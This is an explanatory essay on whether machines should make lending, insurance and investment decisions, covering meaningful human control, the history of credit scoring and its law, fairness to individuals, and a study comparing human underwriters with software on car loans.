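# Should machines make credit, insurance and investment decisions? Human judgement, fairness and control

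## What it means to hand an economic decision to a machine

Banks decide whom to lend to, insurers decide which claims to pay, and investors decide what to buy and sell. For most of the history of finance, people made these decisions, usually with some freedom to depart from the rules. Scores, models and software agents now determine many of them, sometimes without anyone reading the file. A decision is automated when a rule, score or model determines the outcome and no person weighs the case. Human judgement, also called discretion, means that a person weighs the facts and may depart from any rule or score.

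Lenders once treated "character" as the foundation of a borrower's creditworthiness, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume. From the 1930s they used statistics to link applicants' attributes with the risk of default. Credit registries later supplied standardised records of late payments, credit cards and insolvencies. These records led to the credit score, a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of repaying. This process tends to leave out soft information, which is hard to record as data, such as why someone missed a payment.

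People disagree about whether all this is a gain, and evidence from one company supports both sides. Upstart, an American online lender, uses machine learning in its underwriting (deciding whether to lend to or insure someone, and on what terms). The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Upstart approved applicants with low credit scores twice as often as a hypothetical lender would have. An American NGO also tested Upstart with three applicants who had the same degree, job and income but had attended different colleges. The applicants from Howard University, a historically Black college, and New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving one, would have paid significantly more in fees and interest than the one from New York University. Both findings can be true of the same model, though three applicants are a small sample, and the price gap may reflect real differences in default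 risk, which may in turn come from past discrimination.

People who argue about such cases are weighing four values, often without saying which. Quality is how accurate and consistent the decisions are. Fairness concerns who bears the mistakes and whether similar people get similar treatment. Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Control is the power to steer, correct or stop the system. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mostly emphasises quality, promising more effective fraud detection, faster service and better decision-making. A regulator worried about markets may accept these claims and still object on grounds of control.

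### Four kinds of automation

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks her bank for a £12,000 loan to replace a van, and the bank refuses. She missed two credit card payments three years ago, while she was in hospital. At least four different processes could have produced that refusal, and people call all of them automation.

The simplest way to hand a decision to a machine is to give it a fixed rule, such as refusing a loan to anyone who has missed two payments in the past five years. A person wrote the rule, and anyone can read it. It treats everyone with two missed payments alike, whether or not they missed them because they were in hospital.

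A statistical score is less blunt. Analysts choose a limited list of attributes and use records of past borrowers to calculate how much each one counts. The missed payments lower the electrician's score, and her years of steady income partly offset them. She can usually guess which attributes matter, because their link to repayment tends to be obvious.

A machine-learning model searches a much larger mass of data for anything that correlates with default, without anyone specifying the pattern in advance. The German company Kreditech found that a particular font on an applicant's devices was an important variable. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* cites another study in which customers with no financial app on their phones were about 25% more likely to default than those who had one, while customers with a mobile loan app were 26% more likely to default. Correlations like these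 can help a recent immigrant with no credit history in the country, but they also make the decision opaque. The lender may not know what drives its scores, and if it does, it has a reason not to disclose it, since applicants could install or delete an app to improve their scores.

Agents built on language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, work through many steps with access to other software. An agent might request the electrician's bank statements, look up her business, check the loan policy, write the refusal and send it. A scoring model's designers know which facts will go into it, whereas an agent may choose some of the facts it uses as it works, and a mistake in an early step can carry through to the refusal letter. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum of industry and regulators, suggested that firms may use such agents in material decisions, with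 the agents acting on their own across several systems (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Credit scores are often mistaken for decisions, but a score is a prediction and becomes a decision only when the bank attaches a cut-off to it. An AI agent can go through all four stages without pausing at a point where a person would naturally intervene.

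### One refusal, four human roles

The kind of software only partly determines who is in charge. A crude rule can run for years with nobody watching it, and a bank can limit a sophisticated agent to drafting notes for a loan officer. So a description of the electrician's refusal must also cover what people did.

Suppose first that a loan officer decides whether to lend to a business owner. He has her credit score, but he also asks about her missed payments, hears about a hospital stay, and refuses anyway because she seems to have too few orders. She knows who refused her and can argue with his reasons. She may also have been unlucky, since another officer might have approved the loan on the same facts. Unwanted variation between judgements of the same case is called noise.

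In the next arrangement, called "human in the loop", the model recommends refusal and the officer must approve it before it takes effect. He formally has the same power as before, but his actual control depends a good deal on whether he can see the reason for the missed payments, how many files he must clear that day, and whether he has developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

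Alternatively, the system sends the refusal within seconds, and nobody looks at the electrician's file. A manager monitors overall approval rates and defaults, and she can switch the model off. If the model is treating hospital patients badly, she will find out only when there are enough of them to change a number she tracks.

In the last arrangement, people only design the system. A team chose the data, the target and the cut-off a year ago, then moved on to other work. Someone on that team could perhaps explain the model, but nobody on it knows about the electrician.

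The letter she receives could be identical in all four cases, but the cases differ in who could have changed the outcome, when, and with what knowledge of her. AI agents are moving firms down this list. At round tables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, which would shift the human role from approving cases towards monitoring and design.

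### How far automation has gone

The best recent official figures for Britain come from a survey published on 26 October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of those, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

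Firms were most reluctant to give AI agents the kinds of decisions this report examines. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The pattern looks similar worldwide. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the industry's five most common uses of AI were back-office functions, led by process automation at 79%.

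Older software automates many decisions without agents, so the low figures for agents understate how much people have handed over to machines. High-frequency trading programs react to market news in split seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each order. A fixed rule can refuse a loan without AI, so a survey about AI may never count it. The previous survey, from 2024, covered AI uses of every kind and gives a fuller picture. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Decision-making was fully autonomous in 2% of all uses. The 2% in the later survey counts firms rather than uses, so the matching figures are not evidence that autonomy stood still.

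These figures also combine lenders, insurers and investment firms. The firms described their own practices to the authorities that supervise them, which gave them some incentive to say that a human decides. That phrase covers both the officer who asks about the hospital and the officer who clicks "confirm" two hundred times a day.

The authorities are preparing for more delegation. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, expects retail finance to shift from human-led, occasional activity to services that are "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated". In trading, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee took up the same danger in November, according to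 Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Having a person approve each trade at each firm might not help much, because the danger comes from many firms' agents reacting together.

### Meaningful human control

If a person can approve a machine's decision without exercising judgement, we need an account of when human involvement counts. The most developed account comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the 2010s, diplomats and campaigners in that debate settled on the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The campaign group Article 36 put the principle forward. It won wide support, partly because "control" seemed more precise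 than a human in a "loop", and "meaningful" drew attention to the quality of that control. But policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so they could not tell which laws or designs should follow from it. Some writers thought that careful planning under existing NATO targeting procedures was enough, while others insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. There is a similar disagreement in lending between those who would trust a well-designed system and those who want a person to look at every file.

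In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aim to supply the missing theory of such control. They argue that a person can be in the loop without having control. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may have too little information to do more than push a button when a light goes on. They draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it results from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Applied to machines, this account gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

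Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Consider a borrower who moves house often because a well-paid job demands it. A model trained on past borrowers, most of whom repaid and stayed put, will lower her score for moving. The bank cared about addresses because frequent moves can signal an unsteady life, but hers do not. The model applies the correlation even though the bank's reason for using it does not hold in her case, so tracking fails, even if the model predicts well on average.

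Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, involved in the system's design or operation, who properly understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. Suppose a bank buys its lending model from a vendor. The vendor's engineers know how the model works but know nothing about the bank's customers, while the credit manager who approved it knows the customers but cannot explain why the model refuses any of them. None of these people satisfies the condition. The example is realistic. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers accounted for 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, and for such systems 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. These figures do not prove that nobody inside those firms understands the systems, but they suggest that bought-in systems are a good place to check for that problem.

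On this account, a bank could meet both conditions without having a person approve each loan, and having one would not guarantee that it met either. Legal accountability is a separate matter. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) notes that the FCA expects senior managers to answer personally for AI systems. This makes a named person accountable, but tracing requires that the person understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lacked the relevant control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

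The theory is weaker when applied to loans than to weapons. Tracking refers to the reasons of those who design and deploy the system, and the electrician is not one of them. A lender could set its model to find borrowers who will accept a bad price because they are desperate or know little about finance, and the model might do exactly that. Ruling out greed because it is not a *moral* reason would require somebody to say which reasons are moral. Control by the bank does not guarantee fairness to the customer.

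### Three objections that sound alike

"A computer shouldn't decide who gets a loan" can mean three different things, and critics of autonomous weapons had already raised a version of each. They said that robots would in practice commit more wrongs than soldiers, that letting a machine control life and death was wrong in principle, and that it would create a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly answer for a harm.

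Someone who objects to machines making loan decisions may mean that machines turn away more sound borrowers, approve more loans that default, or treat some group worse. This is a factual claim, so a better model would answer it. The fair comparison is with loan officers as they actually work.

A different objector holds that delegation is wrong unless certain conditions are met. For example, the electrician should get an explanation and be able to reach someone with the authority to change the outcome, and somebody should answer for the decision if the bank was wrong. A model can meet or fail these conditions regardless of how well it predicts. Meaningful human control is one such view, since it sets conditions under which people may delegate decisions and stay responsible for them.

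The third objection is that delegation is wrong in itself, even if the decision is accurate, fair, explained and open to appeal. The Holy See has taken this position on autonomous weapons. Anyone who extends it to credit needs to explain what a lending decision has in common with a decision to kill, and why handing the decision to software differs from handing it to an employee. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November 2026 of a "new age of delegation", but he stressed that neither delegation nor the risk of an agent's aims diverging from its principal's was new.

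In practice, people confuse the three. A bank that answers the objection of principle with accuracy figures has not addressed it. A critic who concludes from one biased model that no machine should ever decide makes a similar mistake, because a flaw in one model doesn't settle the question of principle.

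## Credit scoring and the loan officer in the United States

The argument over whether a computer should decide who gets a loan began with the scorecard, a simple tool that gives an applicant points for each of a few facts and adds them up. American lenders adopted it gradually from the 1950s on. The loan officers it replaced had used a great deal of soft information, some of which was not useful.

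*‘Lending by numbers’* (Marron, 2007) describes how credit staff in early department stores interviewed applicants and noted whether they looked "shifty", "seedy" or "flashy". They also examined the applicant's neighbourhood, asked local retailers about the person's standing, and kept a written narrative on each customer. An officer could learn about a hospital stay this way, but he could also refuse people because he disliked their looks and call it a judgement of character.

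Mail-order firms such as Sears, Roebuck had used local attorneys and investigators to assess character, but they increasingly relied on standard questionnaires. In 1941 David Durand, working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, applied discriminant analysis to old loan files to distinguish borrowers who had defaulted from those who had repaid. The method, which Ronald Fisher had used to tell varieties of iris apart, finds the combination of measurements that best separates two groups. Other researchers then built models for other lenders and calculated that these would have avoided between 7% and 24% of the lenders' bad loans. They tested the models on loans the lenders had already approved, so they learned little about how the models would perform on applicants the lenders had rejected.

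Fair Isaac did more than any other company to sell the idea of credit scoring. It dates its founding to 1956 and says that it pioneered statistical credit scoring (Fair Isaac, 2003). In 1958, Bank of America and Chase Manhattan issued the first general-purpose bank credit cards. To build a customer base, banks mailed cards to huge numbers of people, too many to interview, and managed these customers with short application forms and a few categories of data. Lenders had a further motive by 1981, when *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributed their interest in scoring to the growth of consumer debt and to concern about discrimination in lending.

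### How a scorecard works

The points on a scorecard stand for changes in the odds of repayment. Odds of 30 to 1 mean that 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults. Suppose a lender sets its scale so that 600 points means odds of 30 to 1, and every 20 points doubles the odds. Then:

odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600) / 20)

default risk = 1 / (1 + odds)

At 580 points the odds of repayment are 15 to 1, so one borrower in 16 defaults, a risk of about 6.3%. At 600 the risk is one in 31, or 3.2%, and at 620 it is one in 61, or 1.6%. Because equal steps in points multiply the odds by equal amounts, the lender can add up the points for each attribute.

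Here is an invented card for the electrician who wanted a loan for her van. The last two columns give the average points of applicants who only just passed and of all applicants.

| Attribute | Her answer | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Two missed payments | 160 | 185 | 195 |
| Time in current work | Over five years | 160 | 142 | 142 |
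| Housing | Renting | 125 | 130 | 138 |
| Recent credit applications | Two | 135 | 143 | 145 |
| Total | | 580 | 600 | 620 |

A clean payment record would have earned her 200 points instead of 160 and raised her total to 620. The two missed payments therefore quadruple her estimated odds of default, and the scorecard has no field for the hospital.

Whether 580 points means a refusal depends on the lender's cut-off, which depends on how much the lender earns from repaid loans and loses on defaults. Suppose it earns £300 on each repaid loan and loses £9,000 on each default. It needs 30 repaid loans to cover one default, so it breaks even at 600 points and turns her down. If it charged more and earned £600 a loan, 15 repaid loans would cover a default. The cut-off would fall to 580 and she would get her van with the same score, provided the higher price did not cause more defaults.

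People also choose the data used to build a scorecard. A lender knows how its own borrowers behaved but not how the applicants it refused would have behaved, so a scorecard built from its records reflects its loan officers' past decisions. The lender also decides what the scorecard should predict, and an applicant's score depends partly on that choice. A scorecard that counts one payment 90 days late as a default will rank people differently from one that counts only loans the lender has written off. Marron lists the definition of default, the thresholds and the categories among the statistician's own contributions to a model.

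### What the law asked of lenders

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and soon added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, divides lenders' methods into two kinds. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Definitions* (2022), describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", based on key attributes. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must meet four tests. Its data must come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period. It must be designed to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests. Its developers must build and validate it using accepted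 statistical methods. The lender must then revalidate it periodically and adjust it if its predictions become less accurate.

In law, any other method is a "judgmental system". The label is misleading because it covers both a loan officer's hunch and a fully automatic formula that nobody has validated.

According to the trade site BankersOnline, the distinction matters only if a lender wants to consider an applicant's age. A system that passes the four tests may give points for age, as long as it does not mark down applicants aged 62 or over for their age. A loan officer has less freedom, and may generally consider age only where it bears on another factor relevant to repayment, such as an approaching drop in income at retirement.

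Regulation B also gives refused applicants the right to know the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender may not say only that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, adds that the reasons must be factors that actually affected the decision. They must come from what the officer reviewed in the file if an officer made the decision, or from the factors in the score if the decision was based on a score.

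One method the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. On the invented card, the electrician scored 25 points below that average on her payment record, eight below on recent applications and five below on housing. Another accepted method uses the average for all applicants. Her payment record still comes first, but housing is now second, at 13 points, and recent applications third, at 10. A lender that gave two reasons could lawfully name either housing or recent applications as the second, depending on which average it used.

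These reasons can help an applicant spot an error, such as a missed payment that was really someone else's, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether hers was too short. It must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a real reason, even if she can't see what her car's age has to do with her debts. The CFPB's sample refusal letter includes "type of occupation". An applicant given that reason learns that her occupation lowered her score, but not why it should matter or whether the lender would reconsider.

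### Capon's objection and the industry's reply

Noel Capon, a professor of marketing, thought this exposed a flaw in scoring itself. Point systems may be objective, he wrote in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), but they also enable lenders to discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. He complained that the designers of scorecards would use any variable that predicted repayment, even if it had nothing to do with how the applicant had behaved. Jeff Sovern, a law professor, quotes a 1982 article about a scoring system that used the first letter of the applicant's surname, which, unlike payment habits, an applicant can't reasonably change.

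In June 1979 a Senate subcommittee held two days of hearings on credit card redlining, which means refusing people cards because of where they live. The Senate Banking Committee published the hearings as *Credit card redlining* (1979). In July the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B, asked for public comment on how the regulation's anti-discrimination rules should apply to credit scoring.

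In the mid-1990s Bank of New York embarrassed the credit-scoring industry by refusing a Toys 'R' Us credit card to Lawrence Lindsey, a governor of the Federal Reserve, because of his score. One factor in the score was how often lenders had recently checked his credit record after he applied for credit. Fair Isaac's general counsel, Mr McCorkell, replied to the critics in American Banker with the industry's plainest defence of scoring. He conceded that Lindsey would probably have paid. But he argued that nobody can predict what one person will do, and that a lender only needs to know how many of 1,000 similar applicants will repay. If 90% would, each of them would "probably" repay, but the lender would still lose a ruinous amount of money. On the scale above, that group would score about 565.

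McCorkell said that people with seven or eight such checks were three times as risky as the average applicant. He also claimed that switching from human judgement to scoring typically cut late payment by 20% to 30% at the same approval rate, but Fair Isaac sells scorecards, so that estimate needs independent support. His best argument was about fairness. He wrote that the refusal was news because people assumed that a well-paid white man with no reported late payments must be a good risk. A single mother from a minority who earned a quarter of his salary and had a couple of minor late payments might be a better risk, he argued, but a loan officer would never have given her a chance.

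This answers those who would go back to the loan officer. It does not quite answer Capon, who asked whether prediction is enough, because McCorkell mostly offered more evidence that scoring predicts repayment. Lindsey's case was also easier for the industry to defend than the use of surnames, since applying for credit is at least something a person does.

Yet Capon's own standard is difficult to apply. Many borrowers default because of a layoff or an illness, as McCorkell pointed out, and a default caused by illness costs the lender as much as one caused by irresponsibility. A lender that considered only conduct would have to ignore other relevant facts, such as whether the applicant's employer is about to close. Leaving out a good predictor also harms applicants, because the lender will approve some who go on to default and refuse others who would have repaid and who will never find out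 why they were refused.

As a compromise, American law banned lenders from considering a list of traits but did not require each variable to have an intelligible link to repayment. Regulation B had also included an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Under this test, a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately harmed protected groups could be unlawful unless the lender had a legitimate business justification. According to the CFPB's page on *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the test in a final rule of April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July.

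A neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if it stands in for a protected trait and somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people by that trait, according to the wording quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The CFPB argues that the Act's text never covered effects. On 29 October, two organisations sued to reverse the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents them. The change matters more for machine-learning models than for the old scorecards, because when software finds a stand-in for race among thousands of variables, there may be no human intention to prove.

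### The right to be treated as an individual

Capon's word "arbitrarily" reflects a common conviction that a lender should judge me on my own merits and not on what other people like me have done. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what this requires of the lender.

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that all judgement generalises, including judgement that seems to concern one person. A loan officer who trusts an electrician because she has run her business for years is relying on what he believes about people who run businesses for years. He can learn something from her missed payments only because people who have missed payments tend to miss more. On this view, a credit scorecard and a loan officer both rely on generalisations, though the scorecard's are explicit and someone has checked them. Schauer accepts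 that we may have good reasons to avoid some accurate generalisations, above all those about race, but he bases those reasons on how such generalisations affect people in society, rather than on a general right not to be judged by statistics.

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests in his 2011 article *"We Are All Different"* that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information about her that is reasonably available, statistical or not. A lender that looks only at an applicant's surname fails this test because it could easily have learned more. A model that uses 500 variables might do better than a loan officer who uses a short form.

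Benjamin Eidelson thinks that the kind of information matters as well as the amount. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), he bases his account on respect for autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives. He argues that to treat someone as an individual, we must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has used that capacity. When we predict her choices, we must also not treat her as if she were incapable of choosing otherwise. Eidelson allows lenders to use statistics, but he objects when they let facts about a person's group displace the evidence of what she has made of her life.

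A Finnish case shows where these accounts differ. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. He had no payment defaults on record with the company or in the national credit register. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an outside scoring service had rated him on factors such as his gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, in proportion to how common bad credit records were in each group. Svea Ekonomi did not ask about his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

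Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 that this was multiple discrimination. It prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. According to the equality network Equinet, the company had defended itself on economic grounds and said that no outside body should set its credit criteria. It announced an appeal but never filed one. The Finnish financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, later reminded banks that they are responsible for lawful lending even when an outside agency supplies the assessment.

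Schauer can condemn the use of gender, but he has trouble explaining why it was so bad in this case. Finnish speakers are the large majority in Finland, and men have not historically struggled to get credit because they were men, so the usual worry that a generalisation will deepen a group's existing disadvantage hardly applies. It still seems wrong to refuse credit to a man who has never defaulted because other men have defaulted.

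One fault under Lippert-Rasmussen's test is that the company did not ask about income on its order form, though it could have. Lenders have some room for excuses, because whether the information was "reasonably available" depends partly on how much asking would have cost relative to the profit on a small loan for building materials. But suppose Svea Ekonomi had asked about income and kept gender and language in the score. It would then have used more relevant information than a lender that left them out, so by this test it would have treated the applicant more as an individual. The tribunal's ruling suggests the opposite. The test also gives lenders a reason to collect ever more data. In an essay for the IMF, Nikita Aggarwal warns that constant data collection ties borrowers to a "data self" and makes them less free to act, for fear of harming their credit.

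Eidelson comes closest to explaining the complaint. The man did not choose his sex, his age or his first language, and none of them is evidence of how he handles money. His clean payment record was some evidence, though a thin record can also look clean. Svea Ekonomi checked it, but apparently only to see whether it ruled him out, and then based its decision on group averages. Eidelson's account would still allow a lender to count gender a little, provided it gave the man's own record due weight. To explain a complete ban, we also need the separate principle in discrimination law that certain traits should not affect access to credit at all. American law applies the same principle to sex, so a US lender could not lawfully have used this score either.

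According to AlgorithmWatch, the tribunal also claimed that nobody can infer ability to repay from a place of residence, even with statistical methods. This is harder to accept, because if residence and default are correlated, a lender can infer something, however weakly. The tribunal had a better argument, that the lender had neglected the man's own finances, and did not need to deny the correlation.

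None of the three accounts gives an applicant a right to a human judge. The store clerk who refused a "shifty" customer ignored the person's own record as completely as Svea Ekonomi did. The electrician's complaint is different because her score did use her own record. On Eidelson's account, her missed payments matter as evidence of how she runs her life, and her hospital stay changes what they show. A lender that wants to treat her as an individual has to let her explain the hospital stay and take it into account. It could do this by adding a question to the form and revising the scorecard, or by giving an officer the time to listen and the authority to overrule the score.

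## Car loans decided by underwriters and by software

A loan officer who can overrule the score may treat the electrician as an individual, but he may also make the lender's decisions less accurate. Psychologists were arguing about this trade-off while credit scoring was still new. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts, who weigh the facts about a person and form a view, with formulas that combine those facts in a fixed way. He reviewed about twenty studies that had used both to predict outcomes such as success in training and relapse into crime, and the experts were hardly ever more accurate.

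In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two did about equally well. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material, which weakens the case for having a loan officer hear about the hospital.

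Meehl did allow for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula, because whoever built it had no reason to include broken legs. The electrician's hospital stay looks like the same kind of exception. But people with the power to overrule a formula tend to see exceptions where there are none.

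Experts also disagree with one another. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters separately priced the same cases. Executives expected any two premiums to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two, so if one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might well ask for $16,700. A formula gives the same answer every time for the same case, although that answer can be wrong.

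An audit of this kind measures disagreement but can't show which underwriter was right. To find that out, a lender would have to give real applications to both people and software and then wait to see who repays.

### A lender that tried both

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced an automated system alongside its underwriters and assigned each application at random, with equal odds, to one or the other. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed the results in *Rise of the Machines*. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans. The loans were subprime, meaning they went to people with poor credit. The average interest rate was about 19%, and more than one borrower in five defaulted.

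The underwriters followed written guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The software was fairly simple, closer to a scorecard than to a machine-learning model. It put risk factors such as credit score and income into an equation that the lender had estimated by regression.

The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. Both figures are relative changes and look smaller next to their baselines. The default and interest levels here are estimates based on the averages for all loans.

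| | Underwriters | Software | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on the amount invested | 26.4% | 29.1% | +2.7 points | +10.2% |
| Loans that defaulted | 23.7% | 22.1% | −1.6 points | −6.8% |
| Average interest rate | 18.7% | 19.1% | +0.44 points | +2.4% |

The lender made $29.10 on every $100 invested when the software decided and $26.40 when its underwriters did. About two in five of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated their outcomes. But the gaps were nearly the same among the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their original term, at 2.5 percentage points for profit and 1.7 for defaults.

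The lender randomised the applications, but the comparison covers only those that became loans. For that to happen, the lender had to approve the applicant and then outbid rivals, because dealers offer a customer's loan to several lenders. In slides on the paper, Indarte (2021), a finance scholar at the Wharton School, said she would have liked to see data on rejected applicants, to confirm that the two groups started out alike. But the software made about 49% of the loans, so it didn't get its results by lending to far fewer people. And when Jansen and colleagues compared borrowers with similar scores, debts and cars, the software's advantage in defaults grew to 2.1 points.

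### Why the underwriters did worse

The software's advantage over human underwriters was largest on difficult loans, where defenders of human underwriting would expect experience to count most. Jansen and colleagues had a model predict defaults among the lender's older loans and classed the kinds it misjudged most as complex. *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results worsened while the software's stayed fairly stable. Among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, the software earned 5.3 points more profit. It also earned 2.6 points more among those with high scores and low debts, so "similar" perhaps understates its advantage on easier loans.

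One explanation is that people can't combine many risk factors at once. An underwriter can see that a low credit score is risky and that a large loan on an old car is risky, but will find it much harder to judge, file after file, how risky the two are together.

Underwriters also had reasons to make loans that were not the most profitable for the lender. Indarte notes that they earned about $41 per contract on average, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A low interest rate wins more contracts, and any default comes later.

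The clearest sign of this was at a threshold in the lender's rules for the loan-to-value ratio, which compares the size of a loan with the value of the car. The ratio can exceed 100% because buyers also borrow for taxes, insurance or what they still owe on their last car. Above 125%, the lender demanded a higher rate from risky borrowers, which made its bid less likely to win. The underwriters' loans clustered just below 125%. Jansen and colleagues found that these loans went to borrowers with worse credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the software's loans at the same ratio, and at especially low interest rates. After three years, the software's loans had defaulted less often, and this advantage was eight percentage points larger just below the threshold than at nearby ratios. The underwriters do not seem to have exaggerated the value of the cars to get loans under the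 threshold.

Indarte suspected the two explanations might overlap. If complex loans are easier to manipulate, the underwriters' poor results on them could be further evidence of bad incentives rather than of limited ability. She suggested checking whether the bunching below 125% was worse among complex loans. The answer matters to lenders because changing how they pay underwriters can fix bad incentives but not limited ability.

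Noise, by contrast, played only a small part. The underwriters' interest rates strayed further than the software's from what the loan's details would predict, but only by about 0.06 of a standard deviation. The written guidelines had probably removed most of the kind of variation that the insurance audit found. A lender concerned mainly with consistency can get much of it from written guidelines without replacing its underwriters.

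### Who gained

The 10.2% gain went to the lender, and some of it came directly from borrowers, who paid 0.44 percentage points more in interest when software set the terms. Part of that gap reflects riskier borrowers, but borrowers who looked alike on paper still paid 0.29 points more under software.

On a $15,000 loan over five years, the extra 0.44 points costs the borrower roughly $3.60 a month, or $220 in all. That is about 1.5% of the amount lent, compared with the software's extra profit of 2.7%. Many borrowers default or repay early, so the lender collects less than the full $220 on average, and higher prices probably explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from fewer defaults and from slightly better recoveries when the lender sold defaulters' cars.

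Borrowers also benefit when defaults fall, since those who default can lose the car and have a damaged credit record for years. With the software, 16 fewer of every 1,000 loans ended in default. The typical borrower paid a little more and a few avoided a lot of trouble, but we can't tell whether the software gave the same people better terms or chose different people. Borrowers just below the 125% line had benefited from the underwriters' incentives, at least until they defaulted. The experiment gives no information about people who would have repaid but whom either method refused.

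Profit is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, because a lender can raise it by charging more without predicting risk any better. The fall in defaults among similar borrowers is better evidence that the software judged risk more accurately. The improvement was modest, though, and it was measured against underwriters whose pay gave them bad incentives.

### When the past stops being a guide

A model estimated from old loans works only as long as new borrowers behave like the old ones. That changed in spring 2020, when the pandemic put people out of work in industries that had seemed safe, while government payments and payment holidays raised the credit scores of people who were in trouble. An underwriter who reads the news can allow for this at once, but a model won't reflect it until enough new borrowers have defaulted or somebody changes the model by hand.

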